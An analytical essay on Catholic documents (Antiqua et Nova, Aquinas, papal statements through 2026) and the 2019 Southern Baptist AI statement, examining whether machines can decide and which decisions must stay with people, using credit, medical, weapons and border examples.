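The first three steps come from paragraph 39, the fourth from paragraph 46 and the conclusion mainly from paragraph 44.

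The fourth step is half of a contrast that the departments took from Pope Francis's speech to the G7 leaders, printed in the Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). The other half is that human beings "not only choose, but in their hearts are capable of deciding". Francis explained that a decision is a more strategic part of a choice and needs practical evaluation. *Antiqua et Nova* omits this explanation, so readers have to work out what "deciding" means from the rest of the note. Near the end, it quotes the Second Vatican Council on the heart as the place where people "decide their own destiny in the sight of God", which is much more than picking an option.

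Suppose a bank's software estimates an applicant's risk of default at 9% and marks the file for refusal because the cut-off is 8%. This is a technical choice. A loan officer makes a decision by considering whether it is right to refuse this applicant and being prepared to answer for the refusal.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the first four steps. Only people can be guilty of killing, but nobody is guilty of the deaths in an earthquake. Similarly, even if only people can be responsible for a machine's output, nobody may be responsible for a particular output. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Antiqua et Nova acknowledges the problem in paragraph 44, which says that very deep neural networks make it hard to understand how a system reached a result and so to determine who is responsible.

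Antiqua et Nova closes part of the gap by adding that AI systems pursue goals humans have assigned, even when nobody can reconstruct how the systems reach them. It also says that people who use AI for a task and follow its results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". A credit model, unlike an earthquake, has a designer and a user.

*AI and the Vatican*, a sympathetic Catholic commentary, offers another reply, that leaving responsibility impossible to identify is already a moral choice. This seems right, since people can blame a bank for choosing to buy a model whose refusals nobody can explain. But that is different from blaming the bank for turning down a particular applicant. The departments also concede in paragraph 45 that human control may shrink as models learn more independently, and the less control people have, the harder it is to justify blaming them.

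The best resource in *Antiqua et Nova* for dealing with unforeseeable mistakes is paragraph 47, which widens responsibility to include care for others as well as accounting for results. A parent who has done nothing wrong may still have to put right what a child has broken. Similarly, a bank could owe something to an applicant whom its software wrongly refused, even if nobody there could have foreseen the mistake.

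### Prudence in Aquinas's sense

In everyday English, prudence mostly means caution. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian on whose feast day the departments dated their note, meant something more active. In the translation at New Advent's *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself*, prudence is "right reason applied to action", a definition that Aquinas took from Aristotle. It has three acts:

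- taking counsel, or inquiring into what could be done
- judging what the inquiry has found
- command, which applies the result to action

Command is the chief of these, so someone who investigates well, reaches the right conclusion and then does nothing is still short of prudence.

Aquinas adds two requirements. A prudent person must know the particular case as well as the general principles, because every action takes place in a particular case. The person must also want the right things. Aquinas allows that people may call a skillful planner of robberies "a prudent robber", but he considers this false prudence because the robber's goal is bad.

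Software can do much of the work of counsel, such as collecting an applicant's repayment record and comparing it with thousands of others. It can also produce something that looks like a judgment. But on Aquinas's account it would not be prudent, however good its results, unless it wanted what is good.

For the argument to work, deciding must require only the capacity for prudence. Aquinas writes in the same question that prudence in the full sense "cannot be in sinners", so if deciding required full prudence, wicked people could not decide and nobody could blame them for anything. The departments' wording allows the weaker requirement, because they write that only the human "can be" self-aware enough to discern with prudence. A loan officer who takes bribes has that capacity and is to blame for misusing it.

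Since prudence is a virtue, any company that says it can build a virtuous AI is disputing the third step. Catholic scholars discussed such a claim by the AI company Anthropic at a conference in Rome in March 2026, as OSV News reports in *Can AI be a tool for virtue?* By Aquinas's standard, Anthropic would need to show that its model not only gives good answers but also wants the good, and it is hard to say what evidence could show that a model wants the good.

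### Loose words for what machines do

The Vatican departments distinguish choosing from deciding more carefully in their argument than in their vocabulary. In paragraph 3 they write that AI can "make certain choices autonomously", which fits the distinction. But they never plainly state that machines do not decide, and in paragraph 30 they list "making decisions based on quantitative data and computational logic" among the things AI does.

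The departments can defend paragraph 30 by pointing to footnote 7, where they explain that the note's terms for AI's outputs and processes are "used figuratively". But "choice" in paragraph 46 is also a term for something AI does, so it must be figurative too, and the contrast is then between a figure of speech and a real act. The underlying distinction still holds if it is put as a machine selecting an option and a person deciding. But readers can't tell from the verb in a given sentence whether the departments think a person must be involved.

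Aquinas used "choice" more strictly, and by his standard a machine does not choose. In New Advent's *Question 13. Choice*, reason first reaches a "decision" or "judgment", and choice follows as an act of the will. Animals cannot choose in this sense, even when they seem to reason. Aquinas considers a hound that chases a stag to a crossroads, finds no scent on the first two roads and takes the third without sniffing it. He compares such behavior to an arrow flying toward a target and to the movements of clocks, whose order comes from whoever set them in motion.

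The comparison with clocks is imperfect. Aquinas's evidence that animals don't choose was that all members of a species act in the same way, but Antiqua et Nova describes AI as finding solutions that its programmers did not foresee. The comparison with the archer fits paragraph 45 better, because in both a person sets the goal, whatever path the machine takes toward it.

With the phrase "the power they have delegated", the Vatican departments treat delegation as something people already do, and in this paragraph they attach responsibility to it without forbidding it. They don't make clear how much power they mean. To "follow its results" could describe an officer who adopts a recommendation or a bank that sends out its software's refusals without anyone reading them, and in the next sentence the departments return to AI that "can assist humans in making decisions".

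Paragraph 111 of *Antiqua et Nova* quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who wrote that it is "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". Together, the two passages imply that people can hand over power to a machine but remain responsible for how it uses that power.

### Courts and companies

A company can decide to close a factory, and a court can decide an appeal, though neither has a conscience. If these are real decisions, the second step of the argument looks doubtful.

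The obvious reply is that "the company" is shorthand for people with consciences, who do the deciding. Aquinas's account supports this. New Advent's text describes a "political prudence" directed to the good of a whole state. Rulers have it in the way a master craftsman has a skill, and subjects have it in a humbler way, but in both cases it belongs to persons.

The reply works well for a company with one owner but less well for a group that votes. Suppose three judges must rule on whether a defendant owes damages, which requires both that a contract existed and that the defendant broke it.

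| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Should the defendant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the court votes on each issue separately, it finds that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, so the defendant must pay. The voting rule therefore produces a result that two of the three judges think is wrong.

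In an institutional sense, to "decide" is to produce, through a procedure, an outcome that takes effect. A court can decide in this sense, and so can the software at a bank where no officer reads the refusals. The European judges in the SCHUFA case used the word in roughly this way when they held that a credit score could be a decision. The Vatican departments mean something else by deciding, so the ruling does not contradict their argument. But because the word has both meanings, two people could easily agree on every fact about a bank and still disagree about whether its software "decides".

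The court also differs from the bank because all three judges considered the defendant's case, and each can answer for their own vote. People at the bank adopted a rule and bought a system, but none of them considered the applicant.

Some philosophers would reject the Vatican's premise. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) describes proposals to count governments and corporations as moral agents, and a 2004 argument by Floridi and Sanders that even this is too human-centered and that artificial agents should count too. Floridi and Sanders have a point about consistency, since anyone who accepts a corporation as a moral agent cannot exclude software merely because it lacks a conscience.

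The Vatican departments can avoid this by accepting neither. They do ask that "all legal entities remain accountable" for their use of AI, which would include corporations. But they also write that only the human person can be morally responsible, so a corporation's accountability is presumably legal, and moral blame would have to fall on particular people inside it.

### Whether a better machine could decide

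Antiqua et Nova says in paragraph 32 that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". The word "currently" suggests that a later system might. If the argument depended on this limitation, it would weaken as the technology improved, like the worry about biased algorithms behind the European rules on automated decisions.

Footnote 10 of Antiqua et Nova suggests that even a much more capable machine would not decide. It concerns artificial general intelligence, a system that could perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. Even if such a system seemed truly intelligent, the departments write, it "would still remain functional in nature", meaning that it would perform the functions of a mind without being one. The footnote is about intelligence, not conscience, but the same reasoning covers both, because in paragraph 17 the departments hold that the freedom of the will belongs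 to the soul, which better engineering would not give a machine.

Later Catholic texts support the same reading. Parolin (2025) wrote *Message of the Holy Father* on behalf of Leo XIV for a UN-backed summit on AI. It repeats the sentence about moral discernment almost word for word but drops "currently". The omission is weak evidence, since the Vatican is unlikely to settle a doctrinal question in a greeting to a conference. National Catholic Register's *Ancient and New Wisdom on AI, One Year After ‘Antiqua et Nova’* also takes the note to mean that AI remains essentially different from human intelligence, and *AI and the Vatican* calls the difference "one of substance, not of degree".

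"Currently" also matters less than it seems to, because replicating discernment is different from having it. If a system gave advice on moral dilemmas that nobody could tell apart from a wise priest's, it would have replicated the results of discernment, and the "currently" in paragraph 32 would be out of date. The third step would not be affected, because it depends on whether the system has a conscience, whatever advice it gives.

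The drawback of this defense is that no behavior could count against the claim. Catholics may find that acceptable, since they believe in the soul on other grounds. Atheists have much less reason to accept the third step, though the departments also hoped to reach people outside the Church.

Secular philosophers have reached similar conclusions about today's systems without mentioning a soul. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws on Daniel Dennett's view that it can make sense to treat something as having intentions without holding it morally responsible. This applies to infants and complex animals, and could apply to AI. An infant who reaches for a red block instead of a blue one has in some sense made a choice, but we don't hold the infant responsible for it.

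*Beyond Personhood* (2024) contains an argument closer to the Vatican's. If agency is only a matter of mechanism, the ideal AI would simulate a perfectly ethical human, but we still could not hold the simulator accountable. It would be odd, for example, to punish it or demand an apology from it.

Part of the dispute is about words. According to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), engineers trying to build "artificial moral agents" define "agent" broadly enough to include thermostats, and what their term means in philosophy is a separate problem. So an engineer could call a system a moral agent without contradicting paragraph 39. The real disagreement is with people who think a future machine could owe someone an apology. Footnote 10 and the passage on the soul leave Catholics little room to keep that question open, as a secular philosopher can.

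### Objections from theologians

Catholic scholars have criticized the note too. Filipović (2025), who teaches social ethics in Vienna, praised its account of the human person in a commentary also titled *Antiqua et nova*, but thought the departments separated people from technology too sharply. Filipović argued that people always need tools to approach the true and the good, and that relationships with machines change how people see themselves and the world.

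A loan officer who sees a score of 9% before opening the file may read everything in it as a sign of risk. The machine's choice has then shaped the officer's decision, so the two are hard to separate. The officer is still responsible, just as someone swayed by a colleague's opinion would be. But the objection counts against any account in which the machine supplies neutral options and a free mind picks among them. The departments partly concede this, since they write that technology can shape the world and warn users against depending too much on AI for their decisions.

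In a column for the National Catholic Reporter, Delio (2025) made the broader complaint that the Vatican lacks a way of integrating science and religion that could adequately assess technology's influence. If that is true, the third step is probably the most open to criticism, because it relies on an account of the soul that the departments took from older theology and did not test against research on minds or machines.

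Other Catholics have defended the argument by making it stricter. *Truth, Prudence, and Technical Mediation* (Peirats and Arteaga, 2026) reads the note through Aquinas and holds that command, the last act of prudence, belongs to the human person and cannot be transferred. On that view, software might help with inquiry and judgment, but a person must still turn the result into action.

### Responsibility without a reserved decision

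Whether a person must settle every case depends on when the command has to come. The directors of a bank with no loan officer could say that they gave the command when they adopted the rule and switched the system on. Aquinas can support either side. He insists that prudence deals with particular cases, and the directors know nothing about this applicant. But he also writes that experience reduces the endless variety of cases to a limited number that occur "as a general rule", and that knowing these is enough for human prudence. A follower of Aquinas could reasonably let software handle routine applications and leave the unusual ones to an officer.

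The argument in paragraphs 39 and 44 to 46 applies equally to an officer who reverses 30 refusals, an officer who reverses none, and a bank that has no officer reading them. In each arrangement the software has no moral responsibility and people do, so the argument does not settle whether the bank must have someone review the cases. Showing that it must would require another premise, such as that some decisions affect people too deeply for anyone to delegate them.

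Footnote 91 may supply that premise. It is attached to the sentence about who bears ultimate responsibility, and in it the Vatican departments quote Francis's view that decision-making "must always be left to the human person". Read as a rule for every case, this would rule out an automatic speeding fine, and it would be hard to reconcile with a paragraph that describes users as having delegated power. The next sentence of the quotation is narrower. It concerns taking away people's ability "to make decisions about themselves and their lives", which fits a patient's choice of treatment better than a bank's choice of borrowers. The footnote also supports a sentence that is only about who is responsible. The departments set firmer limits on what people may delegate in their passages on particular fields, such as medicine and war.

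## Decisions that Catholic documents keep for people

In its general argument, *Antiqua et Nova* holds people responsible for what a machine does but does not require a person to make each decision. Its discussion of particular fields goes further and names some decisions that people must not hand over to machines. The wording is absolute on medical treatment and killing, and much milder on scoring people.

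| Paragraph | Decision | Wording | Must a person settle each case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | How to treat a patient | "should never be delegated to AI" | Yes |
| 100 | Whether to kill someone | No machine "should ever choose" to do it | Yes |
| 75 | Who gets treatment | Using AI to ration mainly by cost or efficiency "must be rejected" | Paragraph 75 doesn't say, but 74 probably requires it |
| 94 | How to judge people from data about them | "we should be cautious about delegating judgments" | No |
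| 70 | Judgments at work | AI "should assist, not replace, human judgment" | Unclear |

### Treating patients

The note's clearest example of a decision reserved for people is in paragraph 74, which says that decisions about treatment, and "the weight of responsibility they entail", must always remain with the human person. Requiring only that a person bear responsibility would add little to the note's general argument. A hospital could meet that requirement by naming a doctor to answer for software that prescribes drugs by itself. Paragraph 74 rules out this arrangement because it requires a person to make the decision too.

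The departments derive the rule from what doctors and nurses owe their patients. They write that responsibility for decisions that affect patients' lives is central to the profession, so its members must use "all their skill and intelligence" to make ethical choices and must respect informed consent. This reason would still hold if a machine made fewer mistakes than any doctor, because the duty would still belong to the doctor.

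A doctor can infer roughly what deciding involves from the same reason. Suppose software proposes an antibiotic for each of 40 patients on a ward, and the doctor signs all 40 orders in two minutes. Formally, she has made every decision. But three seconds per patient is far too little time to use all her skill and intelligence, so paragraph 74 also counts against recommendations that are binding in practice. The departments don't specify how closely the doctor must review each recommendation, or whether she should form her own view before seeing it.

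*Antiqua et Nova* supports using AI for "assisting the diagnostic work of healthcare providers" (paragraph 72), which suggests that software may help diagnose a patient while a person decides on the treatment. In practice, the two can be hard to separate. Once a scan shows a certain kind of fracture, there may be only one sensible treatment, so whoever reads the scan has nearly made the treatment decision.

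Paragraph 73 raises a different concern, that patients will end up dealing with a machine and become lonelier as a result. A doctor in another city who decided every treatment on a ward without meeting anyone there would comply with paragraph 74, but the departments would probably still object.

The footnote to paragraph 74 cites two speeches by Pope Francis, to the Minerva Dialogues in 2023 and to the G7 in 2024. On the cited page of the 2023 speech, which the departments also quote in paragraph 94, Francis urges only caution about delegating judgments. He says on the cited page of the G7 speech that decision-making must always be left to the human person. The departments seem to have turned a general principle and a call for caution into a firm rule for medicine. The rule has the same standing as the rest of the note, but "never" is probably the departments' own word here.

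### Rationing care

In paragraph 75, the departments reject using AI to determine who should receive treatment when this is "based predominantly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency". They object to the standard, so the objection mainly limits how people set the rule. They quote Francis's view that hospitals should use resources without "penalizing the most fragile", and a committee of doctors that rationed by cost would violate this as much as software would.

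There is a serious case for efficiency, though. Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed, and no patient who needs it survives without it. Most patients need the bed for five days and have an 80% chance of survival with it. One frail patient needs it for 20 days and has a 60% chance. In those 20 days the hospital could treat four of the other patients in turn, and on average 3.2 of them would survive, compared with 0.6 if it gave the frail patient the bed. A system that maximized survivors would turn the frail patient away whenever enough others were waiting.

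The departments would presumably reply that the frail always lose under such a rule. But they wrote "predominantly", which allows efficiency to be one consideration among several, as when a hospital ranks patients by urgency and breaks ties by expected length of stay.

Paragraph 74 most likely requires a person at that hospital to decide who gets the bed, because the decision also determines how the other patients are treated. Paragraph 75 alone would allow software to apply the better rule by itself.

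The departments also warn in paragraph 75 that biased medical software can multiply its errors across many patients. This is a good reason for care today, but unlike the duty in paragraph 74, it would weaken if the systems improved.

### Killing in war

In paragraph 100, the departments object that lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify and strike targets without direct human intervention, lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment and ethical decision-making". In a footnote, they add a 2024 statement by Holy See diplomats at the United Nations that such weapons can never be morally responsible subjects capable of complying with humanitarian law. The departments use the lack of moral agency here as a reason to keep the decision itself for people, while elsewhere in the note they use it only to settle who is responsible.

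The rule is a quotation from Francis: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." The verb "choose" is a little surprising, because in paragraph 46 machines can choose but not decide. If the word has the same meaning in paragraph 100, the rule forbids a machine even to select the person to be killed, whoever gives the order to fire.

That is probably more than the departments intended. They define the weapons by the absence of direct human intervention, so the definition excludes a system that proposes targets for an officer to approve. But this narrower reading leaves a large gap. An officer who approves 60 proposed targets in an hour, one a minute, has intervened directly in every strike, even though the machine has done almost all of the choosing.

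The departments repeat Francis's call to ban the use of these weapons, starting with a commitment to "ever greater and proper human control". Since control can increase by degrees, this commitment reads as a step toward the ban rather than a substitute for it. For other military uses of AI, they ask for "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny", a condition an army could meet.

Keeping a person in charge of each strike would not answer all the objections in Antiqua et Nova. Paragraph 99 quotes Francis's concern that remote control has made people less aware of the devastation weapons cause. That concern also applies to a drone pilot who decides every strike from another continent. The document also warns that autonomous weapons make war easier to start, a problem that arises when governments decide whether to go to war, before anyone selects a target.

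### Scoring people and judgment at work

The departments are mildest about decisions by banks, employers and welfare offices, which judge far more people than armies do. Paragraph 94 deals with "social scoring", or evaluating people by their behavior, characteristics or history. Quoting Francis's 2023 speech, the departments advise caution about delegating judgments to algorithms that process such data, which companies often collect without people noticing. A bank could follow this advice and still delegate credit decisions, for example by testing its model for a year before using it.

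The quotation becomes firmer as it goes on. A person's past behavior "should not be used" to deny them the chance to change, and "we cannot allow" algorithms to exclude compassion, mercy, forgiveness or the hope that people can change. These sentences limit what may be done to a person, whether a human or a machine decides. Taken literally, the first would stop a human banker from refusing a loan because of an old default. That would make it hard to run a bank, so the sentence is more plausibly aimed at records that count against someone forever.

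Software can meet part of this requirement. If the bank's model ignored defaults more than three years old, everyone would get a second chance by rule. Mercy is harder to build in because it usually means making an exception to an otherwise sound rule. If a woman defaulted last year because she was paying for her son's funeral, somebody has to be able to hear this and set the score aside. Paragraph 94 therefore seems to imply an override or an appeal, though the departments mention neither. It does not imply that an officer must read every file first.

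*Antiqua et Nova* omits some decisions that matter at least as much as a loan. In 2023 Francis rejected leaving asylum decisions to an algorithm, but the note does not mention asylum. It lists law among the fields that AI affects but has no section on courts. A judge who relies on software to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend is judging by past behavior, so paragraph 94 applies naturally, but the note never reserves verdicts or prison terms for a judge. The departments describe their list of cases as "not exhaustive", so these omissions do not imply permission.

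Paragraph 70 has the broadest wording of the five. It says that AI should assist human judgment and not replace it, which out of context would cover nearly every decision. But the sentence is in the section on labor. Just before it, the departments quote Francis against letting technology increasingly replace human work, and just after it they warn against reducing workers to "cogs in a machine". They mainly want to protect workers, such as the loan officer, and any benefit to the loan applicant is indirect.

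Even so, the sentence requires more than keeping people employed. An officer who signs every refusal without reading the file still has her job, but the software has replaced her judgment. Paragraph 70 is clearer on this point than the Rome Call, which refers to replacing people but doesn't mention their judgment.

### What "fully" means in the encyclical

In paragraphs 101 to 106 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV addresses the decisions on which the note urged caution. He warns against "fully" delegating decisions about jobs, credit, public services and people's reputations to automated systems. He objects to excluding people without appeal and to selecting them without anyone being accountable.

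Whether the bank with no officer goes against the pope's warning depends on how "fully" is read. On a strict reading, a bank fully delegates a refusal if no person settles it before it takes effect, so this bank does what he warns against. On a looser reading, a bank fully delegates a refusal only if people play no part at any stage, so this bank could comply by naming a director who answers for the refusals and employing someone to hear appeals.

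The looser reading fits Leo's objections better. He singles out exclusion without appeal, which he would have little reason to do if he thought software must never turn down a borrower.

On August 21, Leo XIV (2026) quoted paragraph 106 of the encyclical in his *Address to Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*. That paragraph calls for strong laws, independent oversight, users who understand the technology, and politicians who do not leave the matter to others. He told the legislators that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". Independent oversight makes most sense for systems in use, so Leo probably means to set conditions for automated decisions of this kind, not to forbid them all.

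The conditions still demand a good deal, partly because they may apply to each person affected rather than to the process as a whole. Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs. Software rejects 950, and a manager interviews the other 50 and picks ten. The company has not fully delegated its hiring, since a person chose everyone it hired. But nobody looked at the 950 rejected applications, so the software's output was binding for those applicants. Leo's objections are about people who lose out, so it is more natural to treat each application as a separate decision. The company would then owe each of the 950 a way to appeal and someone who answers for the rejection.

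Appeals also work less well for decisions about reputation than for decisions about credit. In the August speech Leo described "a subtle form of domination when algorithms decide who is seen, who remains invisible". A refused borrower normally gets a letter, but a baker whose shop falls from the first page of search results to the ninth is not notified and may never learn that there was anything to appeal against. The looser reading of "fully" protects people poorly in such cases, which is a fair argument for the strict reading.

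In that speech, the pope says that algorithms "decide", so he is no stricter than the departments about reserving that word for people.

Leo also explained his concern in person at the encyclical's launch on May 25, in an address included in the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). According to Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI* (2026), he had heard "very troubling voices" about autonomous weapons, and about algorithms that can deny people healthcare, employment or security because of unjust and prejudiced data. This convinced him that AI "needs to be disarmed", a term he applied to these algorithms as well as to weapons.

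Engineers might fix prejudiced data, and someone who worried only about that could then accept automated refusals. The objection to exclusion without appeal would still apply, because even a very accurate system will be wrong about somebody, and that person would have nobody to appeal to.

For a Catholic who runs a bank, the encyclical is more useful than paragraph 94 of the note, which advises caution. The encyclical gives her two things to check: whether a refused applicant can appeal, and whether anyone is accountable for the refusal. It doesn't specify how quickly she must hear the appeal, or whether the person hearing it may just consult the same score again.

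### Oversight and non-delegation in October 2026

On October 30, 2026, Leo spoke to AI scientists at the Vatican. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that the Pontifical Academy for Life organized their meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark took part.

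*Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026), an account by a cognitive scientist who attended, gives the English text of Leo's five points. The third point begins "certain decisions must never be delegated". Leo then asks that decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force always remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". He cites paragraphs 198 to 200 of the encyclical for this, presenting it as something he had already taught.

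Requiring human oversight is normally weaker than requiring a person to decide, because a person can oversee a system that decides every case. Suppose a border agency's software turns travelers back automatically while a supervisor watches and can reverse any refusal. The agency has human oversight, but it has delegated the decision to the software.

Translation explains some of the mismatch. In the Italian version of *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) asks for "controllo umano", which can mean control over something or a check on it. The English "oversight" is closer to a check, so the two sentences would seem less far apart to an Italian reader. Leo's example also differs. In English he worries about a person on a "target list", whom an army may kill, and in Italian about a person on a list of suspects, whom the police may only want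 to question.

The three adjectives narrow the gap further. Oversight is effective only if the overseer can change the outcome in time, and responsible only if she answers for it. "Informed" may be the hardest to satisfy. Suppose the police want 100 of the million travelers who cross a border. The software catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, or about 1,000 people. Only 99 of roughly 1,100 flags are then correct, or 9%. A guard who knows only that the software wrongly flags one innocent traveler in a thousand may assume that almost every flag is right.

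An informed guard would have to know this and then look into the traveler's case, which is close to deciding it herself. A supervisor who studied the error rates once a month would also be informed, but only about the system as a whole. Leo does not specify which he means, and the strength of his rule depends on it. His remark that a person in a border database risks becoming "a mere data point" suggests he means the guard who looks at the individual.

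His two sentences are easiest to reconcile if they cover different cases. Killing is the clearest of the "certain decisions" that nobody may delegate. Earlier in the speech, Leo XIV recalls Francis's rule against entrusting a machine with the choice to take a human life, which he calls more relevant than ever. He also urges the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons. He would have little reason to ask for a ban if he thought oversight of such weapons was enough. On this reading, oversight is the minimum for a larger group of decisions, such as those about a traveler's freedom.

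Paragraph 74 of *Antiqua et Nova* forbids a hospital to let software prescribe drugs while a doctor supervises. Leo's speech would allow this if it meant that oversight is now enough for all decisions that affect human life. But the stricter rule for medicine presumably still stands, because Leo's examples were lists and databases, and a short speech to scientists is an unlikely place to relax a rule.

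*Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments* (Hale, 2026) quotes Leo's August 28 address to the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, in which he called it "one of the serious problems today" that people are entrusting decisions about human life to machines. Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute's attention to AI* also describes this as a warning. The phrase is broad, and for an audience of public administrators it could cover a benefits claim as well as a matter of life and death. In the sentence Hale quotes, Leo did not say which of these decisions governments should take back.

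In the last of his October points, Leo asked for institutions that would let people examine and challenge decisions about developing and using AI, with remedies for any harm. The decisions he mentions are those of the people who build and deploy the systems, so the proposal only resembles a right of appeal. A traveler might be able to challenge the border agency's choice of software but still have no way to get her own name off the list. The remedies come closer to helping her, but only after she has been harmed.

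## What the Southern Baptist statement lets AI do in moral decisions

The Vatican departments reserve certain decisions for people field by field, while the American evangelicals who signed the 2019 statement address moral decisions in general in one short article, the third of twelve. They welcome AI's help with such decisions but deny that people can hand over their accountability for them. Whether they would let a machine settle a case is less clear, and readers disagreed about this within weeks of the launch.

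### A permission beside a limit

In every article the signers affirm one thing and deny another. The ERLC published an explainer just after the launch that gives a highlight from each article, with dots to mark most of the cuts. These are the four articles that bear most on who decides, shortened further:

| Article | The signers affirm that | The signers deny that |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Image of God | God created each human being in his image | Technology should ever "usurp or subvert" the dominion God gave to humanity alone |
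| 3. AI and humanity | People may use AI "to inform and aid" reasoning and moral decisions | People "can or should cede" moral accountability or responsibilities to AI |
| 9. Security | AI has legitimate uses in policing and surveillance | Anyone should use it in ways that "seek to dehumanize, depersonalize, or harm" people |
| 10. War | Love of neighbor and just war principles should govern AI in war | Human agency or moral culpability in war "can be delegated to AI" |

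Pairing an affirmation with a denial suits doctrine, where the denial can rule out a misreading of the affirmation. It works less well for sorting cases, because a use of AI can fall under neither. Suppose the bank with no loan officer names a director to answer for its software's refusals. The software does more than "inform and aid", so Article 3's affirmation doesn't cover it. But the bank has kept its accountability, so the denial doesn't clearly cover it either.

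### The task, the authority and the blame

A person who turns to a machine for a moral decision might hand over the work of finding an answer, the authority to decide, or the blame if the answer is wrong.

The signers willingly let AI do a good part of the deciding. According to Word&Way's *Evangelicals Issue Principles on Benefits, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they welcome AI because it "excels at processing data and making determinations" and often exceeds human ability. Officials commonly use "determination" to mean a decision, as when a welfare office makes a determination of eligibility. Since the signers concede that AI may be better at this than people, they can't base their limit on machines making too many mistakes.

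The Southern Baptist statement is clearest about blame. In a passage that Christianity Today quotes at length, it denies that people "can or should" hand over moral responsibility to "any form of AI that will ever be created". Since the statement says people can't hand it over, "should" presumably forbids acting as if they had. For example, a clerk who tells an applicant "the computer turned you down" hasn't moved any blame onto the computer, but he is acting as if he had.

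It is difficult to tell whether the Southern Baptist statement gives AI the authority to settle moral questions. Article 3 ends with the sentence "Humans alone bear the responsibility for moral decision making." Responsibility can mean having to answer for something, as a ship's captain must answer for a collision that happens while she is asleep. In that sense, people answer for moral decisions however they come about. Responsibility can also mean having a job to do, as a club treasurer has the job of doing the accounts. In that sense, software that settles a moral question has taken over a human job.

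In the denial, "responsibilities" could mean duties or blame. The plural favors duties, because that is what "responsibilities" usually means. But the signers write that God will judge only humanity and that technology is not a moral agent. Those are reasons for keeping the blame with people, and they seem to count for more than the plural.

Article 1 gives some support to the stricter reading, because dominion is a kind of authority. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage* quotes the full denial, which rejects using technology to usurp or subvert the dominion God has entrusted "solely to humanity". But to usurp power is to take it without permission, and the bank's directors gave permission. "Subvert" is broader. It would cover a town that handed so many decisions to software that its people no longer governed much of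 anything, even though they had approved every step.

Russell Moore, then the ERLC's president, sounded stricter at the launch. Strode reported that Moore spoke of "the temptation to outsource moral decisions to algorithms", which concerns the decisions themselves. But the remark was spoken, and he may have been loosely restating Article 3.

### Judgment by God

The signers expect God to judge people "on the basis of our actions and that of the tools we create". The Catholic argument is that people have conscience and prudence and machines lack them, whereas the evangelical argument depends more on people's accountability to God. If engineers built a machine that seemed to have a conscience, a Catholic would have to argue that the appearance was misleading, but an evangelical could reply that God will not judge the machine.

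The contrast is not complete, because the Southern Baptist statement also makes a claim about capacities, much like the Catholic one. It says technology is "incapable of possessing the capacity for moral agency or responsibility". But Article 3 does not explain what this capacity consists of, and someone who doesn't believe in a last judgment has little reason to accept either claim.

For a believer, God's judgment closes the responsibility gap. If forty engineers, a data supplier and a bank's board all contributed to a wrongful loan refusal, a court might be unable to divide the blame among them, but an all-knowing God could. Taken literally, the statement's wording might even make an engineer responsible for things her software did that nobody could have foreseen. Christians could read it less strictly, because in Luke's Gospel the servant who did not know his master's will receives a lighter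 punishment.

An applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses needs help before the house is sold, and the last judgment won't provide it in time. She needs a person she can identify now, as the Vatican departments ask. Belief in God's judgment may motivate a Christian banker to provide one, but it doesn't determine how he should do so or who must settle the case, because God can judge directors for making a rule as easily as an officer for signing a decision.

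### A car that applies a human rule

The ERLC's explainer gives an example in which people set a moral rule and a machine applies it. Engineers have to program self-driving cars for unavoidable crashes, which raises the question of whether a car should always minimize deaths or put its passengers first. The agency says that such questions "must be decided on by humans" and that Christians should take the lead in deciding them.

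Under this approach, people set the rule and the car applies it to each case. The car's output is binding because a passenger would hardly have time to intervene. At 30 miles an hour, the car would travel 66 feet in the second and a half a passenger might need to react. The explainer is good evidence that the ERLC could accept a binding output in 2019, but weaker evidence of the signers' views, because they signed only the statement.

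Even when people choose the rule, the car also has to estimate the risks before applying it, and those estimates can determine who gets hurt. Suppose it must either hit three pedestrians or swerve into a wall and endanger its one passenger. It estimates that each pedestrian has a 50% chance of dying and the passenger 80%. On average, going straight would kill 1.5 people and swerving 0.8, so a car that minimizes deaths swerves. If it had misjudged its speed and put each pedestrian's risk at 20%, its estimate for going straight would be 0.6 deaths, and the same rule would make it hit the pedestrians.

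Sometimes nobody will have chosen the rule either. The explainer gives self-driving cars as an example of machine learning, and a car trained on years of human driving could develop a tendency to protect its passengers that no engineer intended. That would not meet the ERLC's demand that humans decide, unless someone at the company noticed the tendency and approved it.

The ERLC calls these cars "artificial moral agents", although the statement's signers deny that any tool is a moral agent. The ERLC probably meant "agent" in the broad sense that engineers use, but the term was an awkward choice for explaining a document that rejects the idea in its ordinary sense.

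The sharpest criticism of the statement came from Joshua Swamidass, an evangelical who uses AI in medical research, in The Wall Street Journal (2019). Using the same example, he wrote that the signers make humans exclusively responsible for moral decisions, yet a Tesla may have to choose between its passengers and a pedestrian. The signers seemed to him to oppose delegating such a decision, "but it's not clear", and he worried that they would discourage technology that saves lives. His own team uses machine learning to determine which kidneys surgeons can safely transplant. If that counts as a moral decision, the treasurer's reading of Article 3 would be a problem for him.

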